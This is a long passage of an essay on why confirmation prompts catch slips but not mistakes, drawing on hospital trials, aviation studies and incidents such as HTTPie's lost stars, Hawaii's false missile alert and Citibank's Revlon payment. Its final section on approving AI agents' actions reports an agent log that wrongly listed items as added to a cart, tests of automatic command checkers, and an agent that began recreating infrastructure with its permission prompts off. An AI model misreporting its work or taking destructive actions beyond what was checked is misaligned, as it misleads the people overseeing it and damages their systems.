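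These studies give little reason to think that effort itself reduces slips. Clinicians made fewer slips when the software drew their attention to the patient's identity, whether by making them enter it, keeping it on screen for a few seconds or displaying a face, but not when it only added work. Effort may still be a useful way to get attention, especially for things like databases, where designers can't show anything as recognisable as a face, although they can choose more distinct names.

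### What US guidance now recommends

The US government publishes its advice on patient identification as one of the SAFER Guides, a set of recommended practices for electronic health records. Hospitals in a federal payment programme have had to assess themselves against the guides every year since 2022. Weatherford and colleagues describe the patient-identification guide's latest revision, which began in 2024 with a review of research published since 2016.

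The revised guide recommends that hospitals take patients' photographs at registration and display them in several places in the record. The 2016 version mentioned a photograph only as one of several details a record might show. The new guide also recommends making neighbouring names on a list look distinct, and it drops the advice to limit clinicians to one open record. It grades photographs and distinct names as "strong", meaning that studies have found improvements with them. Warnings about patients with similar names get a lower grade, based on expert opinion, common sense or reports of harm.

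According to Columbia University, Adelman's first trial led to a recommendation in the guide that clinicians enter a patient's initials before signing an order. Weatherford and colleagues' summary of the revised recommendations neither includes that step nor lists it as deleted, so the revision isn't a finding against it. The evidence for re-entry is stronger than the evidence for photographs, because re-entry was tested in a randomised trial and photographs only in observational studies. But photographs are easier to justify in daily use because they require no typing and add no further prompts.

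The guide recommends that inpatient staff confirm identity electronically at the bedside, usually by scanning a barcode on the patient's wristband. Staff can bypass this check by scanning a copy of the wristband somewhere else, without confirming who is in the bed, just as they can paste a name from the dialog into a typed-name box. The guide also gives a "medium" recommendation to biometric checks, such as a palm scan before a medication cart dispenses a drug, which are harder to bypass because the patient has to be there. A palm scan is closer to the microwave's interlock than to a typed name because it tests a fact about the patient instead of what a clinician has entered, but it can't test whether the patient needs the drug.

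## Why does the same step let a mistake through?

The hospital studies give good evidence that a confirmation step can stop slips. The argument that it lets mistakes through has five steps:

1. A confirmation step prompts the person to compare the action about to run with the action they intended.
2. In a slip, the two differ. A person who pays attention can see the difference and cancel.
3. In a mistake, the two agree. A person can pay full attention, find exactly the action they intended, and sincerely answer yes.
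4. Extra effort may make the person compare more carefully, but it changes neither the action nor the intention.
5. The answer to a mistaken request will therefore change only if the person meets, or remembers, something that contradicts the belief behind it.

In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, a thesis on errors that airline pilots had reported, Alexander (1998) describes a slip that a confirmation step might catch. Air traffic control cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood the instruction but entered 3,000 in the altitude alert window. A request to confirm 3,000 feet would have given the captain a good chance to notice. But a captain who had misheard the instruction as 3,000 would have confirmed it. Alexander argues that pilots can't detect this kind of error themselves, because what they do matches the instruction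 as they understood it. The controller can detect it, because the controller knows both the altitude in the instruction and what the aircraft is doing.

Step 5 is the most open to challenge, because people sometimes abandon a request without learning anything. An engineer who mistakes orders-2 for a spare copy may find typing its name tedious and postpone the deletion, so the database survives. But tedium also discourages people from deleting real spare copies, and the engineer will still believe orders-2 is a spare when they return to the job.

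A more serious challenge is that the contradicting fact may already be in the person's memory. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, discuss "inert knowledge", which people have but don't recall when they need it. Accident investigations often find that those involved knew the relevant facts but saw their importance only afterwards. Woods and Cook suggest that recall may depend on having enough time to take in the situation. If so, even a plain pause could stop some mistakes. The engineer might remember, while typing, that a colleague moved the live orders to orders-2 last week. The argument doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it often, since the name "orders-2" is no more likely to bring back that memory on a second reading.

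### Deleting "my most important file"

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman retells a standard joke about confirmation prompts. A person tells a computer to delete "my most important file". The computer asks whether they want to delete it, and they answer yes. It asks whether they are certain, and they answer yes again, more firmly. They realise what they have done, and swear, only when the computer reports the deletion. Norman treats the loss as the person's error.

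Norman gives two reasons why such prompts fail. The prompts appear right after the request, when people are usually certain they want it carried out. People also tend to focus on the action and overlook the object, so they confirm the deletion without checking what they are deleting. If the person in the joke had meant to delete a different file, the deletion was a slip, and two prompts failed to catch it. The first prompt named the file, but the second gave the person nothing new to compare with their intention.

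The joke depends on a file name that reveals the file's value. Someone who deliberately chose that file, thinking it worthless, could have learned from the prompt that it wasn't. Few real names reveal this much. The name "orders-2", for example, doesn't indicate that the database is live.

Norman also describes two ways of closing a window he meant to keep open on his own computer. In one, he wants a capital W to begin the word "We", but he presses Command instead of Shift and so gives the command to close the window. A dialog appears where he expected a letter, and the surprise alerts him. In the other, he has finished with a window of temporary notes and wants to close it without saving. He is looking at the notes, but the computer applies the command to a different window, the one he last worked in. He expects a dialog, so he doesn't read it before choosing not to save, and he may lose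 a lot of work.

Norman presents the second case as a mistake and concludes that warnings are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes". He then decides that it was both types of error, because giving the command with the wrong window active was a memory slip, while accepting the dialog unread was a mistake. By the working test in the first section, the loss itself was a slip, because he would have stopped if a colleague had told him which window he was closing. His example is therefore weak evidence about mistakes, but it explains why some slips get past a confirmation prompt. An unexpected prompt can reveal the wrong operation just by appearing. To discover the wrong object, the person has to read the prompt, and someone who has just asked for a deletion has little reason to be surprised by a deletion prompt.

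Norman recommends displaying both the action and the object prominently, perhaps by enlarging the object or changing its colour. This should help the engineer who misclicked, but not the one who believes "orders-2" is the spare copy, because that engineer expects to see that name.

### How people notice their own errors

If the argument is sound, people should catch their own slips more easily than their own mistakes, and Reason thought they did. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he wrote that mistakes are much harder to detect and can go unnoticed for long periods, and that even after something is noticed, people may disagree about whether it was a mistake. He devoted a chapter of *Human Error*, *The detection of errors*, to how people discover and recover from errors, because he thought nobody could eliminate them altogether. *Prospective issues for error detection*,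 by Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, also gives intention a central role in classifying and dealing with errors.

Alexander reviews several experiments on error detection. In one, from 1984, Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They detected 87 per cent of their execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes. The argument predicts a gap in this direction, though people still found about half of their method errors without help.

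Allwood also recorded how people found their errors. They suddenly realised that something was wrong for 64 per cent of execution errors and 23 per cent of method errors, and noticed a strange-looking result for another 22 and 26 per cent. Routine checks, made without any suspicion of an error, found only 2 and 5 per cent. These checks are the nearest thing in the study to answering a confirmation prompt. Few execution errors were left for them to find, but they still caught only about one in seven of those, and about one in ten of the remaining method errors.

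In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using a database. In one condition, the complexity of the tasks varied over four sessions, while in the other, people looked for a different item in the same record each time. They made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 (86 per cent). The results, as Alexander reports them, don't divide neatly between slips and mistakes.

| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
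|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Undetected, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |
| Found through a strange result, first condition | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Found through a strange result, second condition | 4% | 10% | 37% |

In the first condition, people missed slips about as often as mistakes. In the second, they missed far more knowledge-based mistakes, but caught rule-based mistakes almost as often as slips. They usually realised both of these kinds of error suddenly, so people can sometimes catch themselves applying the wrong rule without first seeing an odd result. Reason averaged the findings of Allwood, Rizzo and a third group and reported that people detected 86.1 per cent of their skill-based errors. Alexander objects that this figure combines slips with lapses, which people may notice at quite different rates.

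The lower half of the table fits the argument better. When people caught their knowledge-based mistakes, they mostly needed a strange result to alert them, which they rarely needed for slips. In a database search, an odd result wastes a few seconds. When an engineer deletes orders-2, the first odd result may be a customer who can't place an order. A confirmation prompt appears before there is any result, so people lack the cue that most often exposed knowledge-based mistakes in the experiment.

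Everyday errors follow a similar pattern. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* analysed nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study and sorted the ways people noticed them into three broad groups. In action-based detection, people notice the action itself going wrong. In outcome-based detection, they notice an unexpected result. Limiting functions are constraints that prevent a wrong action from starting or continuing, like a door that won't open with the wrong key.

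According to Alexander, 75 people kept the diaries, and outcomes revealed 39.5 per cent of their errors. Action-based detection accounted for 11.2 per cent, limiting functions for 7.6 per cent and other people for 15.6 per cent. The remaining 26.2 per cent were lapses, which Sellen treated separately. When the intention itself is wrong, the action matches the plan, and only the outcome can reveal the error. The diaries can't establish how often people miss their mistakes, because nobody can record an error they never discover. People probably also didn't record mistakes that did no visible harm.

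### When the evidence doesn't change the answer

Someone who sincerely answers yes needs contradicting information to change their mind, but that information isn't always enough. Operators in a nuclear emergency can misjudge the state of the plant even with many instruments in front of them. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes findings that Woods and others had combined from several studies of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies. When operators misjudged the plant's state, the correction came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view.

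Woods and Cook call the underlying problem fixation. An operator's first assessment usually fits the partial information available then. As new evidence comes in, the operator may miss it, discount it or reinterpret it to fit. Several teams in major accidents seem to have done this, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Alexander reports a study in which 36 marine engineers made 86 errors in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. About a quarter of the errors were wrong identifications of a fault. The study supports the view that people accept a partial match between what they expect and what they see without looking for evidence against it.

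The engineer deleting orders-2 could do the same. If the dialog shows that the database last changed two minutes ago, and the engineer thinks it is a spare copy, they may conclude that the copying job just ran. The time of the last change is accurate and relevant, but it fits the false belief as well as the truth. A statement that orders-2 contains 300 orders that exist nowhere else would be much harder to explain away, because a spare copy can't contain them.

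Another person can help because they may not share the belief, or may know something that contradicts it. Aviation routinely uses this check by having pilots read instructions back to the controller. A pilot who misheard 8,000 as 3,000 will read back 3,000 in good faith, and the controller has a chance to correct it. Like someone retyping a database name, the pilot only repeats what they believe is right, but the controller is listening and knows the correct altitude.

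### Pilots, nurses and forgotten steps

Alexander's own findings support a clean division the least. She took reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that lets pilots report incidents confidentially. Two researchers independently classified 245 reports and found 101 lapses, 94 mistakes and 49 slips.

Air traffic controllers detected most errors of every type. Pilots detected 14 per cent of their own slips and 19 per cent of their own mistakes, and who detected the errors did not differ significantly, in statistical terms, between slips, lapses and mistakes. When Alexander sorted the errors by level of performance, she found that pilots had caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors (50 per cent), but only 18.9 per cent of their skill-based errors and 10.3 per cent of their rule-based ones. This surprised her, because earlier research had suggested that errors in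 solving new problems were the hardest to notice.

Her explanation is that pilots who are improvising know they might be wrong and watch for signs of it, while pilots who apply a familiar rule feel sure and don't look. This fits the numbers, though 24 errors is a small sample. If so, confidence matters as well as the type of error. An engineer who half suspects that orders-2 is in use may go and check when asked to confirm, while one who has deleted numbered copies for years will simply confirm.

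But we can't tell from the reports how often pilots catch each type of error. A pilot who enters 3,000 instead of 8,000 and corrects it a second later has nothing to report. Pilots also have an incentive to report violations that a controller has already seen, because reporting can spare them a penalty. The slips in the database are therefore mostly ones that nobody caught quickly. Alexander also had to leave out many reports that didn't describe how somebody found the error.

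A much older hospital study suggests that people don't always notice their slips. In 1962, Barker had an observer watch nine nurses give medication. The observer recorded 93 errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. The study classified errors by what happened, so we can't tell how many were slips. The most common error, at 37 per cent, was failing to give a dose.

Confirmation steps can also let omissions through. Suppose an engineer means to back up orders-1 before deleting it, but forgets the backup. The prompt mentions only the deletion, which the engineer intends. Norman would count the forgotten backup as a slip, yet the engineer can read the prompt carefully and still answer yes. Confirmation friction therefore helps mainly with slips that are visible in the prompt. A checklist item about the backup would make the engineer more likely to remember it.

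### A worked example

How much a confirmation step helps depends on the mix of errors. Suppose people approve 10,000 actions, and 20 of those approvals are errors, 10 of them slips and 10 mistakes. Suppose also that the step stops 41 per cent of slips, the reduction that re-entry achieved in the hospital trial, and no mistakes. On average, 5.9 slips and all 10 mistakes remain, so the total falls from 20 errors to 15.9.

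If the 20 errors were 2 slips and 18 mistakes, the same step would leave 1.18 slips and all 18 mistakes, or about 19.2 errors in total. The step prevents the same share of slips in both cases, but it prevents 20.5 per cent of all errors in the first case and 4.1 per cent in the second.

The general formula is:

errors left = S × (1 − a) + M × (1 − b)

S and M are the numbers of slips and mistakes without the step, and a and b are the shares of each that the step stops. If b is zero, the total number of remaining errors cannot fall below M, even if the step stops every slip.

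Assuming that b is exactly zero is too strict, because a pause may help someone remember something and an unsure person may look again. No study described so far measures b for a confirmation step, so the table uses several values for it and keeps a at 41 per cent.

| Share of mistakes stopped | Errors left from 10 slips and 10 mistakes | Errors left from 2 slips and 18 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.9 | 19.2 |
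| 5% | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| 41% | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The value of b matters most when mistakes far outnumber slips. With 18 mistakes and 2 slips, a step that stopped 5 per cent of mistakes would prevent slightly more mistakes than slips. Stopping one mistake in nine would prevent as many errors as stopping both slips. With this mix, a designer would gain more from stopping slightly more mistakes than from making people type more carefully.

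The value of b could also be negative, because people might think less carefully before making a request if they trust the confirmation step to protect them. If this raised the number of mistakes in the second mix by 5 per cent, there would be 18.9 mistakes and 1.18 slips, or 20.1 errors, slightly more than with no step at all. This is only a possibility, but a very small effect would cancel the benefit.

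The formula counts errors but leaves out how much damage each one does. Someone who misclicks may notice at once and have time to limit the damage, while someone who makes a mistaken judgment may carry on for days without realizing it. If mistakes do more harm on average for this reason, a step that stops only slips prevents an even smaller share of the damage than of the errors.

The step also takes time whenever people confirm a correct action. They complete about 2,440 confirmations for each error prevented in the first mix, and about 12,200 in the second. If each took the 6.6 extra seconds that re-entry took in the hospital trial, preventing one error would take about four and a half hours of people's time in the first mix and 22 hours in the second.

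## What happened when people confirmed something they misunderstood?

In three well-documented incidents, someone answered a confirmation prompt sincerely but was wrong about what they were confirming. In a fourth, a trader made a slip and clicked past hundreds of warnings. We can't use cases like these to estimate how often confirmation steps fail, because people rarely write up the occasions when a prompt made them stop. But unlike hospital order logs, they show what people believed and what was on their screens.

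### HTTPie's 54,000 stars

HTTPie is a free program that developers use to send requests to web services. By early 2022, about 54,000 people had starred its GitHub repository, and more than 1,000 were watching it for updates. Starring a repository bookmarks it, and the number of stars is a public measure of popularity. When an owner makes a public repository private, GitHub permanently removes its stars and watchers. In *How we lost 54k GitHub stars*, HTTPie's creator, Jakub Roztočil, explains how he lost his own project's stars and watchers this way.

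Roztočil was trying to hide an empty profile page. GitHub takes the text of a profile from a repository with a special name. For a person, the repository has the same name as the account, and Roztočil had just made his own, jkbrzt/jkbrzt, private. He then set out to do the same for the HTTPie organisation. Under the same pattern, its profile would have been in httpie/httpie, but that repository held the program itself. GitHub uses a different name for organisations, and the profile was in httpie/.github. The post now calls the program's repository httpie/cli, but a blog entry with the same title, *How We Lost 54k GitHub Stars*, quotes the post with the name httpie/httpie.

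GitHub's dialog warned him that he would permanently lose all of the repository's stars and watchers. He already knew that GitHub worked this way, but he thought he was looking at an empty repository with no stars, so he could have read the whole warning and still agreed.

He confirmed, returned to the organisation's page and was confused to find the empty profile still there and the program missing. After a moment he realised what he had done and tried to reverse it, but GitHub wouldn't let him for half an hour, while it finished removing the stars. GitHub later declined to restore them, citing side effects and cost, although it had once restored stars for its own desktop application.

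It is unclear whether Roztočil had to type the repository's name. He describes a confirmation box and its warnings but doesn't mention typing, so the incident isn't a documented failure of typed-name confirmation. If he did have to type the name, it would have been the one he expected from his false rule, so typing it would have given him little reason to stop.

Roztočil said his brain "switched to auto-pilot mode" because he was repeating a harmless action, which sounds like a capture slip. He had worked on httpie/httpie for years, so he should have recognized the name. If a colleague had told him "you are hiding the HTTPie program", he would have stopped.

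But the rest of his account fits a rule-based mistake better. He applied a rule that was correct for personal accounts to an organisation, where it was wrong, and carried out the plan as intended. If a colleague had said only "you are making httpie/httpie private", he might well have agreed, because he expected the profile to be there. He found the error by seeing a result that made no sense, which is how people in the database experiment usually found their knowledge-based mistakes. "Auto-pilot" probably describes how little he thought about the rule, and people often apply familiar rules that way, so his explanation is compatible with the rule-based reading. His account is the only evidence for either.

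GitHub had the repository's count of stars and watchers, and showing it in the dialog could have stopped Roztočil. He complains that the dialog looked exactly the same for an empty repository as for one with 55,000 stars and watchers. He compares it to a warning that demolishing a house will kill anyone inside, which doesn't help someone who has the wrong address and thinks the house is empty. He wanted the dialog to say how many people were inside, and says this would certainly have made him pause. He says this in hindsight, but it is plausible because a count of 55,000 would have contradicted his belief that the repository was empty.

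He also argues that a dialog should not warn people when nothing is at stake, because needless warnings use up their attention. The dialog he had confirmed shortly before, for jkbrzt/jkbrzt, presumably carried the same warning. Confirming it had done no harm, so he had just learned that he could ignore the warning before he saw it in a case where it mattered. GitHub changed the dialog shortly after he published the post, and he considers the new version better.

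The general warning would have been more useful to someone who had the right repository but didn't know the rule. A few months earlier, developers at the software company Qovery had accidentally published an API key. Philogene (2021), in *We lost 3800 stars on Github in 1 click*, recounts that a colleague made the repository private while the team fixed the leak, and that the company unexpectedly lost about 3,800 stars. The colleague had chosen the right repository, but the team didn't know that making it private would remove its stars. If the dialog already included the warning that Roztočil saw, the colleague confirmed even though that fact was on the screen. Someone trying to contain a leak may not read a dialog closely, or may decide that the stars matter less than the key.

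### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned people across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way, told them to take shelter, and said it was not a drill. There was no missile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the Hawaii agency took 13 minutes to announce the error on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems.

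The alert went out during a drill. In remarks on 30 January, FCC staff said that the agency regularly ran missile drills without telling its warning officers beforehand, to make the drills more realistic. The midnight shift had already completed one that morning without incident, and its supervisor decided to run another. WFDD, a public radio station, reports that the supervisor played a recorded message containing both "This is not a drill" and "Exercise, Exercise, Exercise".

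The officer who sent the alert said in a written statement that he heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", according to Maui Now (2018). He later told reporters that he had been "100 percent sure" the attack was real, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hawaii didn’t have plan ready to manage missile alerts, report says*. Other officers in the same room heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill.

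The prompt read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", according to the FCC staff's remarks, which Hawaii Free Press reprinted. The officer was completely sure, which was all the prompt asked about, so he clicked Yes. That is the right answer for someone who believes that a missile is approaching, and clicking No would have been negligent.

For some time, it was in dispute whether the employee had really believed there was an attack. By the end of January, the FCC hadn't been able to interview him and considered it unclear whether he had mistaken the drill for an attack or had known it was a drill and sent the alert inadvertently, Next TV's *FCC* reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hawaii’s False Missile Alert* called his account "still a point of contention". The FCC accepted it in its final report, published in April. The report said that he had "believed that the missile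 threat was real" and had failed to hear or properly understand that the exercise was a test, according to a passage quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

Johnson found it unclear whether the alert was a slip or a mistake. If the FCC's conclusion is right, the officer made a mistake, since he sent the alert he meant to send. The main evidence that he believed the attack was real is his own word, and someone who had selected the live alert by accident might prefer to give that explanation. But the recording contained a plain statement that it was not a drill, which makes an honest misunderstanding easy to believe.

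An officer who meant to send a test could not have learned from the prompt's words "this Alert" whether it was a test or a live warning. A clearer prompt, such as "This will send a live missile warning to the public", would have given that officer a good chance to notice the slip. But even this wording would not have helped an officer who believed the attack was real, because he wanted to send a live warning.

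Roztočil's dialog could have shown him the number of stars, but the alert software in Hawaii had no comparable fact to display because it had no data on whether a missile was coming. The officer's colleagues in the same room knew this was a drill, and that information would have stopped him. But the agency didn't require a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out. The two shift supervisors had also misunderstood each other, which left the drill without enough supervision.

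KALW (2018) reports that the FCC recommended having more than one person confirm the wording of a public alert. A second officer would probably have prevented this false alert, since others had heard "exercise" and had no reason to believe in an attack. Requiring more work from the first officer, such as typing "BALLISTIC MISSILE", would not have helped, because he believed the attack was real and would have typed it as fast as he could. That step would also have delayed the warning of a real attack. Checking with a second officer takes time too, but that officer may have heard what the first one missed.

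### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank had three people check a payment in August 2020, and all three approved it. The bank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan that the cosmetics company Revlon had taken out in 2016, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, which repaid the principal about three years early.

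The federal appeals court ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022) takes its account of the facts almost word for word from the trial judge, Jesse Furman. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no easy way to make the payment the bank wanted. Staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that the money wouldn't leave the bank.

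To do this, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, as the bank's manual explained. But the person who entered the payment, the person who checked the entry and the manager who gave final approval all believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough. So the first left FRONT and FUND unset, and the others saw nothing wrong. The manager even noted, when approving the payment, that the principal was going to the wash account.

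Flexcube then warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it didn't give the amount. The staff expected $7.8 million in interest to leave the bank, so the warning was consistent with their plan, and they answered yes. As with HTTPie, the warning was accurate but too general to distinguish what the person expected from what was about to happen. Staff found the error during a routine review the next day. They were so confident in the entry that, even with $900 million missing, they first suspected a fault in Flexcube.

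Seeing the amount would probably have stopped them, because it was more than 100 times what they meant to send and all three knew the intended payment was only interest. Flexcube must have been able to calculate the amount, because it sent the money moments later. The manual also contained the answer, but someone who is sure that one field is enough has no reason to look it up.

This was a mistake by Reason's definition, because the three people carried out their plan exactly, but their plan was based on a wrong belief about how the software worked. The working test is less helpful here because its answer depends on what the colleague describes. All three would have agreed if told "you are setting PRINCIPAL to the wash account", but would have denied it if told "you are sending the lenders nearly $900 million". The same problem came up with the pilots who typed R and set a course for Romeo.

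The settings matched what the staff intended, but the payment didn't. Whether the action matched their intention therefore depends on how it is described, which also qualifies the argument that a confirmation step lets mistakes through because the two match. The staff would have sincerely confirmed a prompt that described only the settings, but a prompt that described the payment would have shown them the mismatch before the money left.

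Extra reviewers help less when they share a false belief. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if the misses come from a false belief about the software that all three hold, they will miss the same errors and do no better than one reviewer. The second and third reviewers at Citibank could have caught a wrong digit in the account number, but not a misunderstanding of Flexcube that they shared. In Hawaii, by contrast, a second officer would probably have known something the first did not.

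Recovering the money took more than two years. Some lenders returned about $385 million, while others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate's summary, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. In February 2021 the trial court ruled that those lenders could keep the money. The appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, and in December Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

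### Citigroup's share order

Prompts that state the actual amount can still fail. In May 2022, a trader at another part of the same banking group clicked OK on a final confirmation box that displayed an amount thousands of times too large.

A trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million. Traders could enter an order by value or by quantity, the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set out its findings and fined the firm.

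This was a slip, because the trader intended to sell $58 million of shares and put the right number in the wrong field. They would have stopped if they had been told "you are selling 58 million units of the index". It would have been a mistake if they had believed the quantity field took dollars, but the regulators treat it as an input error and don't report that the trader believed this.

The trader checked the order's value before sending it, but relied on a single field that was wrong that morning. The field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index's price. Because the price feed was unavailable, the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on, even though the minus sign was visible and other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, which was in the hundreds of billions. This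 looks like the fixation that Woods and Cook described.

The software then opened a box with 711 warnings. Only 18 fitted on the screen at once, and the trader could dismiss the box without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined the firm, and its *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders can't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which they can. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all".

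One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, so it was meant to catch this kind of error. But its warning was at the bottom of the list, and because price data was missing, the warning read only that the software couldn't find the basket's total. Even a trader who had scrolled through all 711 lines wouldn't have seen the total.

The hard blocks removed 58 of the individual share orders, worth $248 billion. A last box, called "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed that 291 orders remained, with a total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the amount the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked OK, even though the total was in a small table rather than a list of hundreds of lines.

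The notices give no reason for this, but the trader was quick. The box of warnings appeared at 08:56, and the first orders reached the firm's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most. Reading all the warnings would have meant going through 40 screens. The trader had also just seen the figure they expected, so they may have regarded the confirmation as a formality.

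Habituation is another likely reason. The PRA describes an earlier incident on the same trading desk, in November 2020, when a trader closed a software warning that some orders would go out with a price limit. The trader said afterwards that traders often got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This time, though, a software update had accidentally applied limits to the firm's own trades, and nobody had told the desk. The trader became suspicious only when the orders took unusually long to complete, and the firm made a small loss.

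The 2020 trader made a mistake rather than a slip, because they sent the order as planned but didn't know the software had changed. Unlike the warnings at HTTPie and Citibank, the warning this trader saw contained the fact that contradicted their belief. It failed because it appeared in a box that traders had learned to dismiss. An internal audit that year had also found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks in the order system.

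In 2022, the trading algorithm received $189 billion of orders after further checks removed seven of them. The algorithm was designed to sell gradually over the day, and other controls suspended most of the orders once selling began. Two teams responsible for watching such trades failed to alert the trader. At 09:07 the trader checked a separate risk screen, expecting the desk's position to be just over $1 billion, but it showed a rapidly growing position in the opposite direction. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and cancelled the order at 09:10. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. Two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

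So friction can fail against slips as well. The trader only had to click through the extra steps, though, so the case isn't evidence about more demanding steps. In the hospital trial, re-entering a patient's details prevented more slips than clicking did. If the order system had asked the trader to type the intended value of the basket, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million. The software could then have compared this with $196 billion and refused the order. This check would have worked even if the trader wasn't reading anything, as long as they typed the figure from memory.

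Both regulators put more weight on a limit that traders can't override. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the market. The firm added one in London 11 days after the incident, also at $4 billion. The block works for both slips and mistakes because it depends only on the size of the order, but this also means it catches only enormous errors. If a trader who meant to sell $58 million entered $580 million instead, the order would still be under the limit, and the firm would again depend on the trader reading a warning.

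## What changes when an AI agent proposes the action?

When an AI agent proposes an action, the person approving it didn't form the plan. An engineer who deletes orders-2 by hand has chosen that database for a reason, even if the reason is wrong. An engineer who asks an agent to clear out unused databases may not have thought about orders-2 until the agent proposes deleting it.

When an agent proposes the action, the comparison that lets a confirmation step catch slips is weaker, because the approver can only compare the action with their request, which may have been vague. If they asked the agent to clear out unused databases, deleting orders-2 fits the request just as well as deleting orders-1. The comparison still works if the request was specific. An engineer who asked the agent to delete orders-1 can see that orders-2 is the wrong database. If they had to type the name from memory, they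 would type orders-1, and the deletion would not go through.

A plan made with the agent beforehand can also give the approver something definite to compare the proposed action with. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they planned work with agents, set limits in advance, watched agents work and reviewed the results.

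An approver can slip by deciding to refuse and then pressing the wrong button. But wrong approvals probably happen more often because the approver misunderstood the plan or didn't read the prompt, and so saw no reason to refuse. The more of these errors are mistakes rather than slips, the smaller the share that a confirmation step designed to catch slips can prevent.

### Command, state and description

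An approver has to judge what the command does, what state it will act on, and whether the agent's description of it is accurate.

An agent's proposed command can be hard to interpret. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that the technical names of an agent's tools often don't make clear consequences such as spending money or deleting something. Programmers may also see a short command that runs a long script they haven't read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested six existing systems that automatically approve or block agents' commands. When the harmful behaviour was inside a tool that the command invoked, even the best system had a harmful-outcome rate of 35.3 per cent. These were programs, but a person who reads only the command lacks the same information.

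The project's state matters because the same command can be harmless one day and destructive the next. For example, "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to an earlier saved version. A programmer with no unsaved work loses nothing, but otherwise the command may discard hours of work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the automatic checker for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, now receives the project's current status before it evaluates such a command. A human approver who sees only the command would have to look up the status.

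An agent's description can also be wrong without intent to deceive. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. If a payment prompt had repeated the log, the participant could have read it carefully and still approved the wrong order.

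Developers know that they see only part of what agents do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were less sure about the agents' decisions, data use and other background activity.

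### How Alexey Grigorev lost a production database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in subjects such as data engineering. On the night of 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the database behind the club's course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev described the incident in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and added details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly.

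He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to configuration files. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed in that file.

That night Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in the same Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

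Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. He let the agent run "terraform plan", which has Terraform, the system that would make the changes, compute a preview of them. The agent then ran "terraform apply" to carry them out. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating all of it again. Grigorev told Rootly that he had expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was already creating them, because he had turned off its permission prompts. He stopped it, asked why there were so many, and learned that the state file was missing.

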